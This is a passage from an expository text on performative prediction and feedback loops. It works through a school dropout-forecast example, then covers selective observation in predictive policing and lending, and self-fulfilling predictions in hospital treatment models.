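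- The performative risk of a model is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data its own use produces.
- Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with the model that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).
- A performatively stable model θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)). It is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A performatively optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). It has the lowest error once its own effect on the data counts.

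The last two definitions differ only in whether the data stay fixed while the institution compares models. To check for stability, it can gather data under its current model and see whether another model fits them better. To check for optimality, it would need to know how each other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as the reason optimality is so hard to certify.

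The school's model has a single setting, the published figure, and the best fit under squared error is the dropout rate the school last observed. The school publishes 20% and observes 30%, then publishes 30% and observes 35%, then publishes 35% and observes 37.5%. The forecasts approach 40%, which is the stable model.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

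ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The size of the shift is the "earth mover's distance" between the old and new datasets, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to match the other. For the school, ε is 0.5.

The other two symbols describe the loss function. The strong convexity γ is its minimum curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. When γ is high, the data determine the best fit precisely. The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in a data point, so when β is high, a small change in the data can move the model a lot. Squared error has γ = 2 and β = 2, so the condition for the school is ε < 1, which means that people respond less than one for one.

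The proof compares two models one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the curvature is at least γ, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The school's factor is 0.5, and its forecasts are 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5 points short of 40%. A factor of 0.9 also satisfies the condition for convergence, but a school that retrains once a year would then need 29 years to cut the gap to a twentieth of its size, compared with five years at 0.5.

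The table shows what happens with other responses. Each sequence starts at 20%, the dropout rate before any forecast, and the rate must stay between 0% and 100%.

| True rate after publishing θ | Dropout rates under retraining | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5θ | 20, 30, 35, 37.5%, tending to 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 − 0.5θ | 20, 10, 15, 12.5%, tending to 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 + 1.5θ | 20, 50, 95, 100%, then no change | 100% |
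| 0.2 − 1.5θ | 20, 0, 20, 0%, without end | 8% |

In the second row, pupils take the forecast as a warning and work harder, or teachers give them more help. The dropout rate swings above and below its resting point before settling there. In the third row, the response is amplifying, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds more than one point to the dropout rate. Retraining then drives the rate up until every pupil drops out, which makes the forecast of 100% correct.

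The fourth row shows the difference between the 1954 result and the 2020 one. A correct forecast of 8% exists, but the school never reaches it by retraining because it overcorrects every year, like the lender whose easier terms removed 1.5 points of default for every point predicted. If the school instead moved only halfway from its old forecast to the new observed rate, it would publish 20%, 10%, 7.5% and 8.1% and soon arrive at 8%. For the school in the third row, half-steps would only slow the climb to 100%.

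The curvature requirement also matters, because with a straight-line loss the best fit lies at one end of the model's range. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining with such a loss jumps between the two ends for ever, however weakly people respond. Their main theorem also assumes unlimited data. A school with 200 pupils would measure a true rate of 40% with a typical error of about 3.5 points, so its forecasts would hover around the stable value.

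### Lower error through steering

A stable forecast is correct, but another forecast may have a lower error. When the true dropout rate is p and the school publishes θ, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

The first part comes from not knowing which pupils will drop out, and the second from the gap between the forecast and the true rate. At the stable forecast of 40% the gap is zero, and the error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the school publishes 0%, 20% of pupils drop out, and the error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The 0% forecast is false, but it has a lower error because publishing it makes the pupils' behaviour easier to predict. It is also the performatively optimal forecast, since the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest at θ = 0.

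The school couldn't learn this from data gathered while it was publishing 40%, because on those data a forecast of 0% has an error of 0.40. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into a part that an institution can reduce by learning (fitting the current data better) and a part it can reduce by steering (changing the data). Switching from 40% to 0% raises the error by 0.16 on the current data, and the change in the pupils then lowers it by 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to change it.

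In this example, steering happens to help the pupils. Suppose instead that 30% of them, rather than 20%, would drop out without a forecast, and that they respond to forecasts in the same way. The stable forecast is now 60%, with an error of 0.24. The forecast with the lowest error is 100%, which leads 80% of pupils to drop out and has an error of 0.20. Under squared error, a school where 80% drop out is as predictable as one where 20% do. An analyst who cares only about accuracy would therefore benefit from pushing the rate towards either extreme, and the starting rate determines which is easier.

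A model that uses features can get the same reward by pushing groups apart. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a coin whose chance of heads depends on a feature and on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the chance is 70% for one group and 30% for the other if predictions have no effect. When predictions do have an effect, the stable model correctly predicts 75% and 25%. The optimal model exaggerates the difference by predicting about 83% and 17%, which moves the true chances further apart, to about 77% and 23%.

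The school also has a reason to exaggerate when pupils respond to the forecast by working harder. The stable forecast is 13.3%, with an error of 0.116. The optimal forecast is 22.5%, which lowers the true rate to 8.75% and the error to 0.099. Under this formula, publishing 40% would stop pupils dropping out altogether, but the error would be 0.16, so the school would not choose it for accuracy.

Prediction error is therefore a poor measure of what the school wants. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that the loss function can reward an outcome directly. The school could score its model by how many pupils drop out. It would then be openly using predictions to influence dropout, but it would have no reason to publish accurate forecasts.

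Calibration doesn't protect the pupils either. The published risk of 40% exactly matches the observed dropout rate, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong. Yet half of the pupils who dropped out would have stayed if the school had published nothing. To discover this, the auditor would need to know what the dropout rate would have been without the forecast.

If people respond weakly to predictions, the choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the school, this bound is 50 points and the actual gap is 40. If each published point added only a twentieth of a point to the dropout rate, the stable forecast would be 21.1% and the optimal one 19.4%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and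 Zrnic, 2021) shows that when responses are stronger, a stable model can be far from optimal. It proposes searching for the optimal model directly and identifies conditions under which performative risk is convex, so that a search that keeps reducing the risk ends at its minimum.

### Correct forecasts without smoothness

Many real uses don't meet the condition for convergence. Institutions often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, and then the outcome jumps. Suppose the school tutors all its pupils if it publishes a dropout risk of 30% or more, and that 10% drop out with tutoring and 40% without it. Any forecast of 30% or more then leads to a 10% dropout rate, and any lower forecast leads to 40%, so no single forecast comes true. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 10% and 40%.

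Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster who can randomise can still make calibrated predictions. The method borrows algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of them adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts that resemble the current one. It picks the forecast at which the weighted overestimates and underestimates balance. If no forecast balances them, it predicts 1 when past forecasts were too low and 0 when they were too high. Errors then largely cancel out, whatever people do in response. After n rounds, the forecaster makes each new prediction with one of the n earlier prediction rules, chosen at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary machine learning. The same method can keep forecasts calibrated within many groups of people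 at once.

In the school with tutoring, such a forecaster could choose each pupil's forecast at random, publishing 29.9% two times out of three and 30% the third time. Overall, 30% of pupils drop out, so the forecasts look right. But the pupils with a forecast of 30% get tutoring and 10% of them drop out, while 40% of those with 29.9% do. No pupil faces the published risk, and pupils are selected for tutoring at random. These forecasts can still satisfy the guarantee because it covers only checks that change smoothly with the forecast, which give nearly the same result for 29.9% and 30%. Publishing 30% for everyone would get every pupil tutored and reduce the error from 0.21 to 0.13.

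Perdomo gives an even starker example, in which a calibrated forecast is nearly useless. An event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is above 50%. The calibrated forecaster's predictions stay near 50% and have an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecaster who always published 0% would have an error of 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time.

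Randomising also helps with stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the earlier restrictions on how people respond "patently false in practice". Their method works however people respond, provided the loss is convex. They count how many models an institution has to deploy before it finds a stable mixture of models, because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but change its model only a few dozen times a year. With their method, each tenfold gain in precision adds roughly the same number of deployments, whereas earlier methods multiplied the number. The number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, so the method looks far more practical for a short credit scorecard than for a neural network with millions of parameters.

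An institution may not want to randomise, especially where people expect equal treatment. Farina and Perdomo show that it can instead average the mixture into one stable model if the response is weak enough (εβ/γ no greater than 1). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that just past that threshold, finding a single stable model becomes as hard in general as finding an equilibrium in games where the players' interests neither fully match nor fully conflict. Computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for that problem. The difficulty arises with many parameters, so the school, which has only one number to set, can easily find its 8%.

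### Measuring the power to steer

The slope in the school's formula depends on who publishes the forecast. If a blogger with no readers published the same figure, pupils would not react, and the blogger could lower the error only by learning to predict better. The school can also lower it by steering what pupils do.

*Performative Power* (2022) turns this difference into a measure of a firm's influence. It defines performative power as the largest change in people's data, averaged over everyone, that the firm could cause by switching from its current action to another one open to it. A school that publishes a dropout forecast of 40% could raise the dropout rate by 30 points by publishing 100%, or lower it by 20 points by publishing 0%, so its power over dropping out is 30 points. If a rule kept its forecasts within five points of 40%, its power would fall to 2.5 points, even though students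 would respond to forecasts as before.

Competition authorities usually use other metrics, such as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which gauges how concentrated a market is from firms' shares of it, and the Lerner index, which gauges how far a firm can raise its price above the cost of producing one more unit. Both are hard to apply to digital platforms, because many charge users nothing, and a count of accounts treats someone who never logs in like someone who visits every hour. Measuring performative power doesn't require defining a market, but it does require knowing what people would have done otherwise. Performative power also reflects how much a firm can change people's behavior, whether or not the change is good for them, so a hospital that persuades patients to take their medicine could score highly.

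### What the equations leave out

In the examples, the response is known exactly. A real school would have to estimate it, and ordinary records may not be enough, even if they include every prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain why in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). Suppose a model calculates each pupil's risk from absences alone. Pupils with the same number of absences get the same prediction, so if many frequently absent pupils drop out, the school can't tell from the records how much of this is due to the absences and how much to the prediction.

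Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which an analyst can separate the two. The predictions may contain some randomness. They may come in steps, as when a model rounds 24.9% down to 20% and 25.1% up to 30%, so that nearly identical pupils get different figures. Or the model may be far more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes, so that its quirks provide the variation. In all three cases, the institution must have recorded the predictions as well as the features and outcomes. Without a record of the predictions, an analyst who assumes that past patterns will continue makes errors that grow with the strength of the response and with the difference between the old and new predictions. A model fitted while the school published 40% would overestimate the dropout rate by 20 points if the school switched to 0%.

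In the basic framework, people also react to each model as if it were the first the institution had used, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Real pupils may stop believing a school whose last three forecasts were wrong. In that case, the order of forecasts matters, and a figure that came true one year may fail the next. Some researchers have extended the theory to populations that change gradually.

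Palacio-Vera models two types of people who revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it, because people's corrections lead to a stable result. If nearly everyone is a tracker, what people believe tends to come true, and the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle to a correct forecast.

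Both types react to other people, but Perdomo's 2025 result assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own features and prediction. For example, a pupil whose friends all get bad forecasts may drop out because they do. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future work.

Pupils also differ, and an average can hide this. Suppose half the pupils are easily discouraged, with a response of 0.2 + 1.5θ, and the other half take a forecast as a challenge, with a response of 0.2 − 0.5θ. Together they respond like the original school, and retraining still leads to a forecast of 40%. At that forecast, 80% of the first half drop out and none of the second half do, so the forecast is calibrated for the school as a whole but badly wrong for both halves. Giving each half its own forecast, the obvious fix, would raise the school's overall dropout rate from 40% to about 57%, because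 retraining would drive the rate to 100% in the first half and 13.3% in the second.

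## Systems that record only what they looked for

The school that published dropout forecasts could count every pupil who dropped out, but a police force learns of many offences only where it sends officers, and a lender learns about repayment only from people it lends to. Selective observation means recording outcomes only where the system's decisions caused someone to look. This causes what Pagan and colleagues call the model loop.

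The best-known case is predictive policing, the use of statistical models to decide where officers should patrol or whom they should watch. PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, adapted a formula for earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate for its area, and the increase fades over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere". Seismographs record a tremor whether or not anyone expected it, whereas a drug sale usually enters police records only if an officer is nearby.

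### An urn with 100 records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas. In its model, an urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she discovers an incident, she adds another ball of the same colour.

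Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black balls for area B, and each visit to either area has a 10% chance of finding an incident. Over the next 1,000 days, she makes about 600 visits to A and finds about 60 incidents, and makes about 400 visits to B and finds about 40. The records now stand at about 120 to 80. Although the areas have equal crime, the new data match the old imbalance, so A's expected share of patrols stays at 60%.

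Individual runs drift away from 60% by luck and then settle at a share that follows a beta distribution, in which the probability density of a share x is proportional to x⁵⁹(1 − x)³⁹. The final share typically differs from 60% by about 5 percentage points. If the urn had started with only 6 red and 4 black balls, the typical difference would be 15 points, and B would end up with most of the patrols about one time in four. An officer who chose her area by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two areas are the same.

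Now suppose B has slightly more crime, so that a visit there finds an incident 11% of the time. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52.4% of the visits. But when B has 52.4% of the records, it gets 52.4% of the visits, and each visit is more likely to find an incident, so 54.8% of the new records come from B. B's share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

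This result concerns the very long run. Starting from 60 to 40 in A's favour, it would take about 6,900 records on average for B to draw level, and more than 100 trillion for B to have 90% of them. The runaway is much faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. They used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier area, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn model allocated all of them to it.

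Police also hear about crime from residents, who can report an incident in an area with no patrol. When reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the same equations give the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is still too high, but the error is much smaller. The calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, however many officers are around.

### Weighting each record by the chance of finding it

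A method from survey statistics corrects for uneven patrols by dividing each area's incident count by its share of the patrols. Police have more chances to record incidents in an area that gets 60% of the patrols, so each incident discovered there should count for less. In the case with unequal crime, 600 visits to A find 60 incidents and 400 visits to B find 44. Dividing gives 60/0.6 = 100 for A and 44/0.4 = 110 for B, which is the true ratio.

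Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. With two areas, they drop each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to its area, and they keep all residents' reports. A police force could do this without access to the vendor's software, because the method changes only the input data. In simulations of PredPol's published algorithm, the unfiltered forecasts swung widely and missed the correct ratio. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but stayed near it.

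The correction works only if the log of where officers went is accurate and officers visit every area at least sometimes. If B gets 10 visits out of 1,000, there is about a one in three chance that those visits record no incidents, which would make B appear to have no crime. A single incident recorded there would count as 100. If B gets no visits, it has no recorded incidents to weight.

The correction also assumes that a visit is equally revealing everywhere. If officers in A stop and search people more readily than officers in B, they will record more incidents per visit from the same behaviour, and dividing by patrol share will not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail when recorded rates do not track true ones. In the urn model, patrols also discover crime but never prevent it. If patrols do deter crime, the corrected figures could lead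 the force to withdraw patrols that were working, just as the hospital might withdraw effective follow-up care.

### Drug records in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose *To predict and serve?* (2016) compared police records with an estimate of where drug use occurred. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

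They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal between the two groups. The algorithm was reproducing an imbalance already in the records. Feedback played no part, because the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to those records.

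To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra records back into its data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places grew steadily wider than it had been without the extra records. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols add records, but not how many they add in practice.

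PredPol said in its defence that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that police data on any kind of crime will reflect uneven police attention or uneven reporting, and that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use being right. Both points are fair, but the loop should still be much weaker for car theft than for drug sales, because people whose cars have been stolen usually have a reason to tell the police, whereas nobody involved in a drug sale does.

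*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used real crime data from Baltimore, found the effect less uniform than in the urn model. It compared three systems and found that treatment of different groups became less equal over time in most scenarios, unless a change in the pattern of crime moved police attention elsewhere. PredPol was generally the fairest and most accurate on average, but its fairness also declined faster on most measures, so a short evaluation could favour a system that does worse later.

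### Arrests in Los Angeles

The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time. Random assignment determined whether a police analyst or an algorithm of PredPol's type had drawn the map, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

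*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested, and no significant rise in total arrests in any division. Arrests inside the target boxes, however, roughly doubled. The North Hollywood figures in the table are adjusted for that division's smaller number of algorithm days.

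| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests doubled in the algorithm's boxes, but arrests per crime did not rise because the boxes contained two to three times as many reported crimes. This is some evidence that officers did not arrest people more readily just because they were inside a box, though residents still saw more arrests.

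The finding on race is weaker than it sounds. Arrests in the boxes made up only about 3% of all arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so even a large change inside the boxes would barely affect a division's totals. Within the Southwest boxes, the Black share of arrests was 70% under the analyst and 76% under the algorithm. With so few arrests, chance could easily produce that difference, but the trial could not rule out a real one of the same size. The data did not include stops and searches that ended without arrest. The American news outlet The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders conducted this research.

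The trial's evidence on crime is also uncertain. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analyst's, but Brantingham and colleagues accept that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

### Why the trial could not find the loop

Lum and Isaac asked how forecasts would change over time if patrols added to the records. Brantingham and colleagues asked whether police arrested different people on days when an algorithm produced the patrol map. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

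The trial's design would have hidden most of a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so both methods used the same growing set of crime records. If Monday's patrols produced extra records, either method could use them to draw Tuesday's map. The loop would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison and largely cancelled out. Matching the analysts on racial bias also wouldn't show that the algorithm was unbiased, because both could be biased.

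A strong loop was unlikely anyway, because the crimes chosen were burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion over. The two sides agree on this more than the titles of their papers suggest. A direct test would keep each area on one method for many months and compare its police records with an independent count, such as a survey of victims.

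### Where forces still use prediction

The technique is still in use, though PredPol's early fame has faded. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 assessment by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, considers prediction promising in its most transparent, place-based forms but finds other results more mixed. It recommends that police forces confirm that their tools work. University of South Florida researchers began a pilot with police in Sarasota in February 2026 to forecast crime and help place patrols, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал.

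In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime in its list of deployed systems, and warns that little research exists on how accurate such predictive crime maps are. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026), the government plans to spend £115 million over three years on identifying, testing and scaling AI for policing, and to publish a registry of the systems that forces use. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty calls for compulsory independent testing and a ban on any system that proves unsafe or discriminatory. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover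 forecasts about places.

Some newer systems select individual people. A September 2026 account on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that US Border Patrol units analyse financial records and other data and pass drivers' details to local police, who stop the drivers without suspecting a specific crime. Selective observation is severe here because searches can find contraband only in the cars that police stop. A count of successful searches therefore provides no information about the drivers the analysis did not flag.

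### The borrowers a lender never sees

In lending, selective observation leaves records missing, whereas in policing it adds bad records for heavily patrolled areas. A refused applicant builds no repayment record with that lender.

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. From only a few old loans, it estimates that people without a credit history have a 25% risk, when the true figure is 15%. It refuses them all, so it collects no new outcomes and keeps the wrong estimate. If it had made the opposite mistake, estimating 15% when the true figure was 25%, it would have lent to them, seen the defaults and corrected the estimate. Ordinary lending therefore corrects a lender that underestimates a group's risk, but not one that overestimates it.

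Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this with a group that made up 15% of applicants and whose successful members were missing from the initial data. The model refused the whole group in every round, despite retraining. They also measured how often a model ranked a random good applicant above a random bad one. On the recorded cases, the model that shut the group out scored 0.811 and a model trained on representative data scored 0.795. On the full population, the scores were 0.660 and 0.756. A lender that compared the two models on its own records would have chosen the worse one. Temporarily tightening the approval threshold just once could cause the same lasting exclusion.

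A rare dataset shows how different the unseen applicants can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) examines small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the normal way.

Screening cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 applicants Monedo refused would have defaulted, the default rate for accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period. Kozodoi and colleagues treat it as representative of everyone who applies, but these totals make that doubtful.

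A simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, in which they knew every applicant's outcome, shows more clearly the danger of testing a model only on accepted borrowers. When judged on past accepted loans, a model appeared to let through about 1.4% bad borrowers. Among new applicants, the figure was 21%. Adding guesses about how refused applicants would have behaved to the training data recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost by seeing outcomes only for accepted borrowers. Rough estimates for refused applicants helped more in testing a model than in training one.

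Fairness checks have the same gap. A lender that compares repayment between groups using only approved loans leaves out the applicants it rejected, whom it may have treated unfairly. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that simple workarounds do not guarantee fair results. Their method estimates the missing outcomes and corrects for the estimator's errors. In partly simulated settings, it came close to a system with access to every outcome.

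### Lending at random in order to learn

The direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse. If every applicant has a known, nonzero chance of approval, the lender can weight each observed outcome by the inverse of that chance, as the police could with patrols. A fixed cut-off gives some people no chance of approval, so weighting cannot recover their outcomes. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues on these grounds that a partly random rule can make better decisions over time than a strict threshold.

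For the hypothetical group without credit histories, about 200 random loans would usually be enough to tell a true default rate of 15% from the 20% cut-off, and around 30 of those borrowers would default. If the group proved creditworthy, every later applicant like them could benefit, but the 30 who defaulted would be left with debt and damaged credit records. In Monedo's random sample, about 1,300 people fell at least three months behind.

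Chien and colleagues warn that random approval may be unethical for this reason. The argument for it is that blanket refusal also does harm, because it turns away people who would have repaid and nobody finds out. By their account, about 26 million Americans are trapped because they need credit to build a credit history. If a lender never tests its refusals, the people it wrongly refuses bear all the harm from those mistakes.

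Meaningful consent to a randomly approved loan is harder to get than it seems. The applicant has asked for the money and agreed to the terms, but she may well take the approval as a sign that the lender thinks she can afford the loan, when its records indicate that she can't. Her agreement doesn't mean much unless the lender tells her this, and some applicants would then sensibly decline, leaving the lender with a less random sample.

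A lender can limit the harm by choosing mostly applicants just above the cut-off, offering them small loans and writing off the losses without reporting them to credit agencies. Each protection also reduces what the lender learns. Applicants near the cut-off reveal little about those far from it, and someone who repays €100 on easy terms might have defaulted on the €1,000 she asked for.

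## What institutions and individuals do with a score

A hospital usually learns what happened to the patients it decided not to treat, whereas a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Feedback can still affect a hospital with complete records, because a death the model predicted counts as a correct prediction even when withholding treatment caused it.

### A model that improves while patients do worse

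*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, to predict from a tumour's growth rate who will live another six months. It then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best prospects. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get it. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the hospital ends up treating only patients who don't benefit.

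A hypothetical example shows how this affects the model's measured performance. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it, so 20 more people die within six months under the new policy. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 before the policy to 0.71 afterwards because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

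A calibration check would reveal the problem here, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if using it changed nobody's treatment, or if the treatment had no effect on the people for whom it did change. Useful and harmful models therefore both lose their calibration. If nothing else at the hospital has changed, the direction of the error shows which kind a model is, because patients who do worse than predicted have probably lost a treatment that was helping them.

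This evidence lasts only until the hospital retrains the model. A model refitted to the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would be calibrated, rank patients well and lead to the same harmful policy, which makes it performatively stable.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with a rising AUC under fairly ordinary conditions, even where treatment worked about equally well for both groups. Their proofs cover only a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also count only the predicted outcome as harm, although patients who lost radiotherapy avoided its side effects too, and some might have preferred that. Doctors do use prognosis to decide when to withhold treatment. For small cell lung cancer, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with poor prospects treatment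 that would probably be futile. Whether withholding it does harm depends on how well the treatment would have worked, which the score's accuracy does not measure.

### Why nobody gets a warning

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are worse than other mistaken predictions because they produce "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, not knowing that a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain uses the forecasts in the usual way and sends extra officers to the hotspots. The officers record more crime there, so the forecasts seem right and the captain has no reason to complain. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. She soon sees that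 crime doesn't match the forecasts and asks what has gone wrong. A third captain keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress, and also sees the forecasts fail.

The captain has made what King and Mertens call a process mistake by treating the recorded crime rate as independent of her own patrols. The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the analyst can say she only made a prediction and the captain can say she only prepared for what was coming. Organisations make responsibility even harder to assign when they separate the people who build models from the managers who use them.

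A prediction can be self-fulfilling even when everyone understands what is happening. Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict that the patient will die or remain severely impaired. Everyone involved knows that the patient will then die, and the decision may well be right. But no one can tell from the death whether the prognosis was correct.

The argument is strongest for yes-or-no predictions. When a model gives probabilities, comparing them with outcomes may reveal a discrepancy, as with the cancer patients who survived half as often as predicted. The discrepancy is smallest when the model was already nearly certain. If doctors give a group of coma patients a 95% chance of a poor outcome, then withdraw life support and all of them die, the result differs from the forecast by only five percentage points.

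### When prevention makes a good model look wrong

Successful prevention has the opposite effect on a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a hospital's model divides 200 patients into a high-risk half, of whom 30% would be readmitted after discharge, and a low-risk half, of whom 10% would. Its AUC is 0.66. The hospital then arranges follow-up visits for the high-risk half, and their readmission rate also falls to 10%. The AUC drops to 0.50, which is no better than chance, so a manager who judged the model by accuracy would switch it off even though it had just helped to prevent 20 readmissions.

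Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a change in AUC can mean benefit or harm depending on who gets the treatment and what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
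| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The readmission example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. The table applies when the mix of patients stays the same, which a real hospital would have to check. AUC can also fall because a model works badly on new patients, so a manager can't attribute every fall to successful prevention.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

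Schools also use risk scores to try to prevent the outcomes they predict. In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first, so a high-risk label should have made a pupil more likely to graduate.

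*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. With an AUC of 0.80, the system ranked pupils fairly well, but its probabilities were too pessimistic.

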